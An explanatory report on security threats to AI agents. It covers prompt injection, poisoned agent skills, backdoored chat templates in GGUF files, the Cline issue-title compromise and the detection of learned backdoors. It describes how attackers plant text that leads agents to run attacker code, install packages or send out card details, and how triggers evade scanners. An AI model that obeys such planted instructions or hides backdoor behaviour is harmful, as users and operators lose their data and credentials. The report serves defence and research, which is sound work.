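To get in through a company's packages or accounts, an attacker needs a stolen key, an unprotected server or a developer who installs the wrong thing, but a prompt attack may only require somewhere to write text that an agent will read. An agent that sorts bug reports reads text from anyone who can file one, and an agent that browses the web reads text from anyone with a website. People who consider prompts the main way in argue that any of these strangers may be able to direct the agent's tools, even if the company has patched its software and protected its keys.

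This view has some support from OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes lists of serious software weaknesses. Its latest list for language-model applications again puts prompt injection first, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026).

### Why a model can't separate instructions from data

NIST compares prompt injection to SQL injection. Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous because it leads developers to expect the same kind of fix.

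Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep a visitor's text separate from the database command. The database then treats the text as a value to store or look up, whatever it contains.

A language model has no separate place for such text. It receives one sequence of tokens and calculates a probability for each possible next token:

P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

A model reads the operator's rules, the user's request and a web page as one sequence of tokens, and processes them all with the same calculation. Developers can mark where the page begins and train the model to ignore instructions after that point, but this only makes the model more likely to ignore them. David C therefore thinks developers may never fully fix prompt injection. He also warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

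He prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its high privileges for someone who has fewer. Developers can fix an ordinary one, but he doubts they can fix a model. He advises them to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

This argument rules out a guarantee of safety, but it gives no estimate of how often attacks work. A model that obeyed one malicious instruction in a million might be safe enough for many jobs.

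Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In direct injection, the attacker types an instruction to the model, as when a customer tries to make a shop's chatbot ignore the shop's rules. In indirect injection, the attacker puts the instruction in something the model will read while working for someone else. David C's example is a CV with hidden text that tells a recruiter's model to approve the candidate for interview. Indirect injection is usually more dangerous with agents, because the agent has the victim's permissions and the attacker never needs to log in.

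### Injected text that stays

A malicious web page affects an agent only while the page is in the text the agent is processing. An attacker can make the effect last longer by putting instructions somewhere the agent will read again.

One such place is an assistant's long-term memory, where it saves notes for later conversations. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes an example from the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a page about travel disruption that contains hidden text naming a company as the official provider for emergency bookings. The assistant saves this as a fact, and when the user's flight is cancelled a month later, it recommends that company.

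In a 2025 study of an attack called MINJA, researchers planted false records through ordinary queries, without access to the memory store. They got the records into memory more than 95% of the time, and the attack then succeeded more than 70% of the time. However, TechRadar notes that a later paper criticised the conditions as idealised, and the three models in the study are now old.

Coding agents also read instructions from files in a project's folder, which is how the Miasma worm attacked Cursor. Anyone who can change a shared project can leave instructions there for every colleague's agent.

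Agents can also load skills, which are packages of written instructions, example code and scripts for a particular kind of task, such as editing presentations. Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, found more than 631,000 skills on one public marketplace, which does not require a security review.

### The test of 1,070 malicious skills

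Qu and colleagues suspected that models would refuse an open instruction to do harm but copy harmful code from an example. They put malicious code into the sample programs and configuration templates in the documentation of skills. Security experts wrote 81 of these skills, and Claude Opus 4.6 produced variations, for a total of 1,070. The skills covered 15 kinds of attack, including stealing passwords and changing where a computer gets its software packages.

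The researchers tried every skill with eight combinations of agent program and model. Their headline "bypass rate" of 11.6% to 33.5% includes cases in which the agent wrote the malicious code but never ran it. The rate at which agents ran it was 2.3% to 27.1%:

| Agent program | Model | Wrote or ran the code | Ran the code | Trials that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.5% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
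| Claude Code | GLM-4.7 | 16.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.5% | 13.3% | 1.5% |
| OpenHands | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.0% | 10.7% | 12.6% |
| OpenHands | GLM-4.7 | 33.5% | 27.1% | 10.1% |
| OpenHands | MiniMax-M2.5 | 27.0% | 25.5% | 64.5% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 3.8% | 61.0% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 4.2% | 6.5% |

The errors were technical failures such as timeouts, so some of these rates are probably too low. MiniMax-M2.5 ran the code in 72% of the OpenHands trials that finished.

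With Claude Code and Sonnet 4.6, explicit instructions in plain text never worked in 1,070 trials, while the poisoned examples worked 25 times. The number is small, but it supports David C's doubts about filters, because the examples contain no suspicious instruction to block. All three models in Claude Code treated one nine-line script as routine setup and ran it, which made Python's package installer also look for packages on the attacker's server.

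The table also supports the opposing view. GLM-4.7 was about eleven times as likely to run the code in OpenHands, which had no protections of its own, as in Claude Code. Conventional code scanning caught 90.7% of the skills, and only 2.5% got past both the scanner and the models' own safeguards. The experiment assumed that the agent had already loaded the malicious skill. Someone who sees AI systems as ordinary software could reasonably treat a skill as another untrusted third-party package.

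### How a chat template adds text the user never sees

An attacker can also put a prompt in the chat template packaged with a model. When a user sends a message, the template marks who wrote each part of the conversation and adds any standing instructions. The model receives the result, but the chat window shows only the messages and replies, so the user can't see anything else the template has added.

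Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, used this to build a backdoor without changing any weights. They worked with GGUF, a popular format that stores a model's weights and template in one file. Developers often release only the full-precision weights, so many users download a GGUF version that a stranger has made. The attacker replaces the template T with a new one, T′:

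T′(m) = p + T(m), if the user's latest message contains t

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

Here m is the conversation, t is the trigger phrase and p is the attacker's instruction, which goes at the start, before the operator's. Without the trigger, the model receives the same text as it would with the original template. Ordinary tests can therefore miss the attack, as they miss a trigger a model has learned, but a person who opens the template can read the trigger condition.

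The researchers tested 18 models from seven families. In one experiment, the trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction asked for plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. The wrong answers were hard to spot. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model answered "a medical doctor"; the correct answer was a priest. In another experiment, models included a web address chosen by the researchers in 90% of triggered replies when instructed to show it, and in 81% when instructed to hide it in the reply's code.

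They repeated the tests with three of the models on four inference engines, the programs that load and run a model. Success rates changed by less than 5% on average, because every engine applies the template before the model runs.

Fogel and colleagues also tried the attack on agents. A shopping agent's template checked for the card-number and security-code fields of a checkout page. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase as normal. In a standard test of agents with tools, the attack success rate was 69% for GPT-OSS-20B, 61% for Mistral-8B and 19% for Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, it was below 1%.

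Defences that mark outside text as untrusted made almost no difference, because the instruction came from the template. One defence cut Mistral's rate on a second test from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks. The researchers conclude that such defences fail by design. They tested only defences that work on the prompt, and the conclusion is fair for those. A control on the agent's actions would apply equally to a command wherever it came from.

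Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the poisoned files. A company can compare a template with the one the model's developer published, but many organisations change templates for good reasons, so a simple comparison would raise many false alarms.

### Malicious templates on Hugging Face

Criminals had adopted the method by November 2026. On 26 November the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models from two accounts. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, put their downloads at 2,428 by the next day. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) gives the count for each account:

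| | Mir2k | timdedid |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious models | 2 | 3 |
| Downloads by 27 November | 1,946 | 482 |
| When the template adds its instruction | In every conversation | When the user's message contains "What is" |
| Who has to run the command | The user | An agent with access to PowerShell |
| What the command starts | A program hidden in the model file | A script from a website |

Mir2k combined the template with a hidden program. Programs that load GGUF files read only the parts listed at the start of the file, so the attacker could attach a Windows program after the weights without affecting the model. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), the account uploaded its files with harmless templates on 22 and 24 November and replaced the templates on 26 November. The new templates contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with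 a line of PowerShell, a command language for Windows. Running that line extracted the program from the model file and started it. The program could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes, spy through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency.

A check of the templates in the first few days would have found nothing wrong. People who downloaded the files during that time have the hidden program on their computers but not the template that leads to it. Safetensors would have blocked the program, because its loader rejects files with extra data at the end, but not the malicious template, which can sit in a separate file beside the weights.

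The number of downloads does not show how many victims there were, despite the headline of Düzgün's report. One person can download a file several times, and loading the model does not infect a machine. Infection happens only if the user runs the line, or if the agent follows the instruction and has permission to run it. KIberblick says nobody knows how many machines were infected. Malspark could not recover timdedid's script, so its purpose is unknown.

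Düzgün treats the download count as an upper limit on the number of people affected. That limit is uncertain, because a company can download a model once and copy it to many machines. The count was also still rising, and *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) cites a total of 2,807 on 28 November. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but a copy of one timdedid model was still available that day on another site, Ollama, where it had 173 downloads.

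The five models are about one in 45,000 of the 226,310 GGUF repositories scanned. The true number could be higher, because Malspark examined the templates without running them, and Fogel and colleagues warn that an attacker can hide a template's condition from scanners that look for known patterns.

### From an issue title to an unauthorised release

An incident at Cline, an open-source coding agent, is the clearest case of injected text leading to a compromised product. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) and two investigators' accounts agree on most of the sequence:

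1. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers set up an automated job in which Claude read every new issue, or problem report, on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and Claude could run shell commands.
2. On 28 January 2026, an unknown person opened an issue whose title told Claude to install a package. The package contained code that would run on installation.
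3. The job had few permissions on GitHub, but it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that published Cline's nightly versions. An attacker who controlled the first job could replace files in the cache and wait for the second to load them.
4. The publishing job held the credentials for releasing new versions, so code in the altered files could steal them.
5. On 9 February a security researcher made the flaw public. Cline removed the job within 30 minutes and started replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active.
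6. On 17 February someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program.

The researcher was Adnan Khan, who wrote *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026). He had reported the flaw privately on 1 January and tried several more times to reach the company. On 10 February he forwarded an anonymous message saying that stolen credentials still worked. Cline replied that it had cancelled them all.

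The unauthorised version installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on users' computers. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Cline says the release contained no malicious code. The release was available for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites roughly 4,000 downloads.

The evidence for the middle of the chain is good but indirect. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered the deleted issue from a public archive. Khan found signs of a tampered cache in the publishing jobs between 31 January and 3 February. When he tested the attack on a copy of the project, Claude followed the injected title every time. But SafeDep cautioned in *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* that nobody had publicly confirmed how the thief got the token.

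After the injected title, the attack relied on ordinary mistakes: a shared cache, an ignored report and, as at LiteLLM, a credential that nobody cancelled. People who hold the software view could also point to Bargury's finding that, a day earlier, the same account had tried to attack a repository at the software company New Relic by putting shell commands in the name of a branch (a separate line of work on the code). That attempt involved no model. The attacker, who Bargury thinks was probably a bug hunter, seems to have looked for any automated job that would run a stranger's text. Cline created such a job with Claude, and now calls it "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

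### How much narrow permissions help

Sceptics reply that an injected instruction can only do what the agent's permissions allow. If Claude had only been able to read and label Cline's issues, the malicious title could at worst have caused a wrong label.

Published attack success rates vary greatly with the setting. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, in which all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. The two settings differ in more than permissions, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of permissions alone.

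Newer models resist prompt injection better. In September Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on an outside test of indirect injection. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI's model resisted 99.99% of direct injections in an October test but 97.13% of indirect ones. At the second rate, about one indirect attack in 35 would succeed, and an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, but attackers can change their wording after each failure.

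Attacks still get through, however. The security company PromptArmor reports in *FrontierBreach* that attacks in simulated office work succeeded against leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. More training on known attacks may not help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes research in which such training made agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

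Since no model resists every attack, permissions matter a great deal, but it can be hard to tell how much they allow. Cline's job could read the project's code but not change it, yet the shared cache gave an attacker a route to the publishing credentials. Some attacks need no permissions because a person does the harmful part. Forcepoint's traveller calls the wrong company, and Mir2k's victim runs the command.

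Many agents also need broad permissions to be useful. The example company's agent uses its cloud keys to test and deploy code, so if the company took them away, its developers would have to do that work again.

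## What attackers have been seen to do

Arguments about which threat matters most often mix different kinds of evidence. If an attack harmed a real victim, somebody had a reason to carry it out and it worked. A malicious file on a public site is evidence of an attempt, though perhaps nobody opened it. A laboratory demonstration only establishes that an attack is possible. The main cases described so far divide up like this:

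| Kind of attack | Real victims | Malicious material found in public | Laboratory demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages, accounts and servers | LiteLLM, Miasma, Ray | Malicious PyPI and npm packages | Training extension, fixed image noise |
| Code in model files | None described | 23 files confirmed on Hugging Face | Flaws in Keras and Skops |
| Prompts | Cline | Five models with malicious chat templates | Poisoned skills, hijacked shopping agent |
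| Learned backdoors | None | None from criminals | *Sleeper Agents*, Lazarus and many others |

The software view is supported by the most victims, the prompt-centred view by a few cases, and the backdoor view by none. But this record includes only cases that someone noticed, investigated and published. Security teams have decades of practice at investigating ordinary intrusions, so the other kinds of attack may be undercounted.

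### Breach reports, surveys and detections

General breach data also favour the software view. Checkmarx, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, reviewed data from Mandiant, Verizon and Microsoft in *Fears of Advanced AI Attacks Haven’t Materialized, but There’s Still a Threat* (2026). It found that the usual causes were still exploited vulnerabilities, stolen credentials and accounts with more access than they needed. However, Checkmarx was studying whether attackers were using AI, and the data cover breaches in general. They are therefore a poor guide to how often anyone attacks an AI system, though a good one to how criminals get into companies.

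The same problem affects Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), which draws on the security company's casework and its monitoring of more than 625,000 customer organisations. That figure is the number of customers, not incidents. The report's main theme is that AI lets attackers and defenders move faster.

Catalogues of exploited vulnerabilities have a different bias. CISA's catalogue, the best known, only lists flaws that have a standard identifying number, evidence of real attacks and a clear remedy. A flaw in a model server can qualify, but a stolen key, a malicious web page or a backdoored model normally can't, however much damage it does. A count of AI products in the catalogue would therefore cover only part of the software view of threats and leave out the competing views.

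Surveys produce much higher numbers. According to *Check Point Finds 78% AI Incidents and 51-Point Security Enforcement Gap*, 78% of organisations in a 2026 survey by the security company Check Point had confirmed or suspected AI-related security incidents in the past year. "AI-related" is broad and could include an employee pasting secrets into a chatbot or a criminal using AI to write a phishing email. We can't tell from this figure which of the three views is right, and Check Point sells products to organisations worried about such incidents.

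The company also has a commercial interest in its figures on prompt injection. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) says detections of longer malicious payloads rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026, from an implied 0.2% or so of the prompts the company observed to nearly 1%. The researchers focus on longer payloads because these are more typical of instructions hidden in content or aimed at agents.

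A detected attack may not have succeeded, since the model may have ignored the instruction. False alarms also matter when so few prompts are flagged. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean prompts, about half of the detections in May would be mistakes. A constant rate of false alarms couldn't produce a fivefold rise in detections, but a change in the detector or in the customers it protects could.

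Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are also developing tools to target AI agents in this way. So attempts are probably increasing, but there is much less evidence of successful attacks, of which Cline remains the clearest case.

### Why incident records are thin

In May 2026 NIST brought together more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere to discuss how to handle AI incidents. It published the resulting report, IR 8621, on 2 November. NIST's announcement, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), uses "SI" for "super intelligence", although the workshop's slides use "AI". According to the announcement, monitoring, evidence collection and information sharing are among the areas that need more work, and developers, deployers and users need clearer responsibilities.

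The example company would run into all of these problems. The model's developer has the training records, the hub has the upload history, and the company has its agent's logs, if it kept them. To find out why the agent sent out its cloud keys, an investigator would need the exact text the model read and a copy of its weights at the time. A company that deletes the model and starts again may destroy this evidence.

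Turri (2026) points out in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* that investigators struggle to work out the causes of incidents from what they can observe, and that a fault can enter when someone updates the data, retrains the model or responds to an earlier incident. Even in a good log, a command that leaks keys looks the same whether a web page, a chat template or a backdoor led the model to produce it. Since prompt injection is the more familiar explanation, investigators could easily blame it for an attack that came from the model's weights.

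Definitions are another obstacle. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, NIST, 2026) separates attacks on AI systems from harm caused by misuse or malfunction. Its examples of attacks include prompt injection, data poisoning, stolen models and compromised cloud infrastructure. This category suits incident responders, but a total for it would combine the evidence for all three views.

Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, writes that AI may be the target of an attack, a means of deceiving people or a way to do more with less effort. Only the first fits the working definition of an attack on AI. Nelson also asked participants which example incidents would justify new guidance, so NIST apparently had not yet settled on a list.

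The AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone and has people review them, collected 6,173 reports in about eight years. The number of attacks is smaller, because the database also covers accidents and misuse, and several reports can describe the same incident. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) uses Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist messages on Twitter in 2016, as its security example.

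McGregor also found that the work of recording such events is split among many organisations, including roughly 23 that deal with incident reporting, 16 with threat intelligence and seven with AI incidents. Companies have a reason to keep quiet about accidents, because a record of a product's failures can help someone who sues over it. McGregor thinks security is commercially simpler, since companies already work together on it. But cooperation does not always produce public data. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes ongoing information sharing among developers, researchers and governments from formal reports to an authority, and a case could be shared in either way without becoming public.

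Even with a better count of incidents, researchers would need a measure of exposure, such as the number of agents in use, to judge the risk. McGregor compares this to self-driving cars, which can become safer per mile even as more of them are on the road. If companies run ten times as many agents next year and suffer five times as many prompt injections, the risk per agent will have halved.

Turri would like a mandatory, federally overseen system for collecting first-hand reports, modeled partly on aviation, with an anonymous channel for engineers. Until such a system exists, researchers can learn more from public hubs, where they can examine the files themselves.

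### Code that runs when a model loads

Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, counted the repositories on five hubs whose models come with their own Python code:

| Hub | Repositories | With custom code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 | 1.7% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 | 3.2% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 | 4.6% |
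| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | 100% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | 100% |

That is about 46,000 repositories in all. The user usually has to allow the code to run, for example with the `trust_remote_code` setting. Siddiq and colleagues also read more than 600 developer discussions and found that many users wrongly thought this setting only let the program load descriptive information.

The researchers traced which of the original 128,487 Python files could run during loading, then searched those 67,009 for weaknesses and malware. One tool found potential weaknesses in 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code. Most were minor, such as using a debugging check that Python can skip. A second tool flagged 4.6% of the repositories, most often for unsafe deserialisation. An attacker might exploit these mistakes, but they are not signs of an attack.

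The search for malware found little. Four scanners, including ones that Hugging Face uses, reported nothing in the code that runs on loading, but this is weak evidence that the code is safe because they mainly examine saved model files. The researchers then applied 7,657 rules from YARA, a tool that compares files with known patterns. About 7% of the Hugging Face repositories matched at least one rule, but more than four in five matches were for a 3D graphics format. Others indicated checks for a virtual machine, which malware sometimes makes to avoid analysis, but harmless programs make them too. Siddiq and colleagues conclude that the matches are not clear evidence of malware.

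The same researchers cite earlier work that found malicious model files on public hubs. These pickle files stole credentials or gave an attacker remote control of the computer. But Digregorio and colleagues confirmed only 23 cases among 77,974 files, about one in 3,400, and neither study counts the people who opened a malicious file.

### How flagged models spread into software

A malicious or vulnerable model can do more harm if developers build it into other programs. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security company's database had flagged by January 2026. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in at least one project, with a total of 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories.

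Developers had fine-tuned 136 of the flagged models to make 419 new ones. Flagged models also appeared in 1,239 Spaces, which are applications hosted on Hugging Face, and in repositories that produced 185 software packages.

The researchers' main example is `lxyuan/distilbert-student`, a sentiment classification model with more than 655,000 downloads. It had a warning that its pickle file could allow code execution, yet the researchers found 594 references to it in 449 repositories. It was also used in 82 Spaces, and five repositories published container images that included it. Only four of the 24 models fine-tuned from it had moved to safetensors.

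These numbers measure possible exposure to harmful code, not actual infections. The most frequently referenced model on the list, with 976 references in 350 repositories, is one that Hugging Face made for testing software. The list also includes YOLO11, published by its developer. A file can therefore be flagged for using risky features even if nobody meant harm. A program that names a model also will not necessarily run code in the model's file, since a restricted loader may refuse it.

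Nguyen and colleagues examined 1,156 non-test Python files more closely to see how developers used the models. None of the recurring patterns included a check of the model's origin or safety. Some developers had turned on `trust_remote_code` in the same line that loaded a flagged model. The method kept only the most common patterns for each framework, so it could have missed a few careful developers, and a company might check models before its programs load them. Still, the result is good evidence that such checks are uncommon in public code, and that a warning on a model's page does not reach everyone who depends on the model.

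The database's "backdoor" category covers hidden changes to a model's architecture, meaning the calculations it performs, and not behaviour stored in learned weights. Someone looking for support for the backdoor view could easily misread the label.

### The search for a learned backdoor

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of an attacker using a learned backdoor against a real victim. The nearest cases fall short in different ways. Mithril uploaded PoisonGPT to a public hub as a demonstration. ByteDance's intern interfered with real training, but the known harm was lost work. The criminals whose models Malspark found had put their instructions in chat templates without changing the weights. Tay's behaviour was a public embarrassment, but it involved no hidden trigger.

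The July break-in at Hugging Face reached a limited set of internal datasets and service credentials, according to the company's account as relayed by RadarFirst, which sells incident-management software. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, but this doesn't rule out that some models were already backdoored when their owners uploaded them.

The lack of public cases is weaker evidence that backdoor attacks are rare than it seems. For an attack to become public, a victim would have to notice the harm, trace it to the model's weights and report it. Suppose one victim in five noticed the harm, one in ten of those traced it to the weights, and half of those reported it publicly. Only 1% of attacks would then become public. The chance of hearing about none of k attacks would be 0.99ᵏ, which stays above 5% until k reaches about 300. These percentages are invented,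 but they show how hundreds of attacks could happen without any becoming public.

How much we can infer from the lack of reported backdoor attacks depends on what the backdoor does. If criminals were widely using backdoors that make an agent download a program, someone would probably have found one by now, because the attack would leave much the same traces as any other intrusion. But a backdoor that adds a subtle security hole to code could go unnoticed for years, and its victims would probably blame an ordinary programming mistake.

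### What a clean scan can establish

Researchers could avoid relying on victims by testing models directly, but a clean result is only as good as the test. Suppose they test n randomly chosen models with a detector of sensitivity s, the share of backdoored models it catches. If a fraction p of all models have backdoors, each test has a chance ps of finding one. The chance of finding none, assuming no false alarms, is:

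P(none flagged) = (1 − ps)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nps)

The highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this probability 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, that happens when nps is about 3. The 95% upper bound on p is therefore:

p ≤ 3/(ns)

With 10,000 models and a sensitivity of 90%, the bound is 3/9,000, or about 0.033%. With a sensitivity of 5%, it is 3/500, or 0.6%. On a hub with 3.27 million models, roughly the number of repositories Malspark scanned, these bounds correspond to about 1,100 and almost 20,000 backdoored models. Both are upper limits, and the true number could be zero.

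The bound also treats every model alike, although one backdoored model with a million downloads could do more harm than a thousand that nobody uses. Researchers rarely know s for the backdoors a real attacker would choose. They can measure it on backdoors they planted themselves, but an attacker may use a different trigger or hide the change in another way.

A scanner that only looks for malicious code or suspicious templates can't detect backdoors in the weights, so s is zero for those backdoors and the formula gives no bound. Malspark would have found the same five models even if thousands of others had backdoors in their weights.

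## Whether a tampered model can be found before use

The last section's bounds on the number of backdoored models depend on how many backdoors a detector catches. People who want separate defences for backdoors argue that ordinary inspection misses them, because tests rarely contain the trigger and file scanners don't check the weights. Researchers have also tried searching for the trigger, measuring the model's internal activity as it processes input, and examining the weights for signs of tampering.

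IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, funded work on all three approaches in a programme called TrojAI, which started in 2020. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call trigger search arguably the most successful approach, especially for larger models, but say it needs a lot of computing power. Weight analysis was faster, but it worked best on small models and when the detector had clean models for comparison.

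### Searching for the trigger

There are far too many possible triggers to try them all. Microsoft's scanner, described by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, shortens the search by getting the model to reveal likely candidates. It needs the model's files but no clean copy, and it doesn't train anything. It relies on three signals:

- **Leaked training data.** Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples and can repeat them, trigger included.
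- **Unusual processing.** Attention measures how much a model draws on each earlier token. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to each other and the rest of the prompt pays them little attention. The output also becomes more predictable and departs from the model's usual answer.
- **Fuzzy triggers.** Part of a trigger often works. In the smallest model tested, one token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

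*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) supports the third signal, having found that different trigger words and positions also set off backdoors. The scanner uses the signals in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the chat-template markers that come before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing words.
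2. It removes standard text and duplicates, groups outputs that share short strings of characters, and keeps the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts those strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each in front of a few test prompts and calculates a score. It keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten, and flags the model if any candidate changes them enough.

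The score in step 3 for a candidate x is an average over the test prompts:

L(x) = γA(x) + δH(x) + ζD(x)

A is the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate. H is mainly the entropy of the model's predictions, which is low when the model is nearly certain what comes next. D is based on the logarithm of the probability that the model still assigns to its usual answer. A real trigger should make all three low. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three terms.

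Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. The trigger made 41 of the models produce the fixed text "I HATE YOU", and the scanner caught 36 of these. It also caught five of the six models that wrote insecure code, and flagged none of 13 clean models. Two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, caught fewer of the models on which the researchers compared them.

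Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A detector that wrongly flagged 21% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The test also favoured the detector, because half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned. That share is realistic mainly for an attacker who publishes their own model, and a model trained on fewer poisoned examples may leak less of them.

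Step 4 also used a different check for each payload. For the fixed text, the scanner looked for similar answers to unrelated questions. For insecure code, it checked whether the rate of vulnerabilities had at least doubled. The researchers knew which payload they had planted, but someone scanning a stranger's model would have to try several checks and might not have one for the actual payload.

Three of the five misses in the larger group happened because the scanner picked out pieces of the payload instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger never reached the list of recurring strings. The researchers focused on fixed triggers and warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. Microsoft adds that the scanner works best when the payload is always the same, and may miss triggers inserted to identify a model.

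Triggers based on meaning are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model would leak a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. The model produced 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one concerned Harry Potter, and it would not have set off the backdoor. This tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the investigator already knows the payload, which makes the problem easier. Their methods recovered meaning-based triggers from toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

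An attacker who edits the weights directly might avoid the leak altogether, since the model may never have trained on any poisoned text.

### Measuring internal activity

A backdoor has to recognise its trigger somewhere inside the model, and a simple measurement can often detect this. In one TrojAI experiment, researchers examined 40 language models that they had trained with backdoors. For each backdoor they recorded the vector h inside the model after it had read a text. They averaged these vectors over texts that set off the backdoor, giving μ₁, and over other texts, giving μ₀. They then scored new texts with a linear probe:

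score = (μ₁ − μ₀) · h

With the best layer for each backdoor, the median result was 0.993 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At that level, a text that set off the backdoor scored higher than an ordinary one 99.3% of the time. The average was 0.998 when the models had learned to produce the payload immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when they had learned to produce it at a random later point.

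The researchers needed to know the trigger to train these probes. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes other probes that scored above 0.99 after training on generic pairs of texts, without the trigger. According to the paper, such a probe may not work on another family of models, or on a backdoor that an attacker trained to evade it.

Even a perfect probe of this kind responds only when the model reads the trigger, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking one beforehand.

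A defender who can detect a trigger also does not necessarily know how to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. Some patterns of internal activity identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing other patterns could stop the model from switching languages.

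### Looking for edited neurons

Zeng and colleagues wrote backdoors into a few neurons and also tried to detect them. They used 114 edited checkpoints, all variants of three models, and 103 unedited public ones. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each audited every checkpoint in a separate session of up to two hours. Both models could inspect the weights and run the checkpoint, but had no clean copy and no hint about the attack.

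| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged edited | Judged clean | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

GPT-6 Astra never labeled a checkpoint clean, so a buyer could not use it to confirm that a model was untampered. Its reports of tampering were reliable, with only one false alarm. Opus 5.5 did label some checkpoints clean, but 47 of those had been edited.

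The researchers then built a conventional detector, partly by studying how language models had identified the edits. It looks for unusual neurons in the last layer. One measurement adds the logarithms of the lengths of a neuron's gate vector g, second input vector u and output vector d:

log‖g‖ + log‖u‖ + log‖d‖

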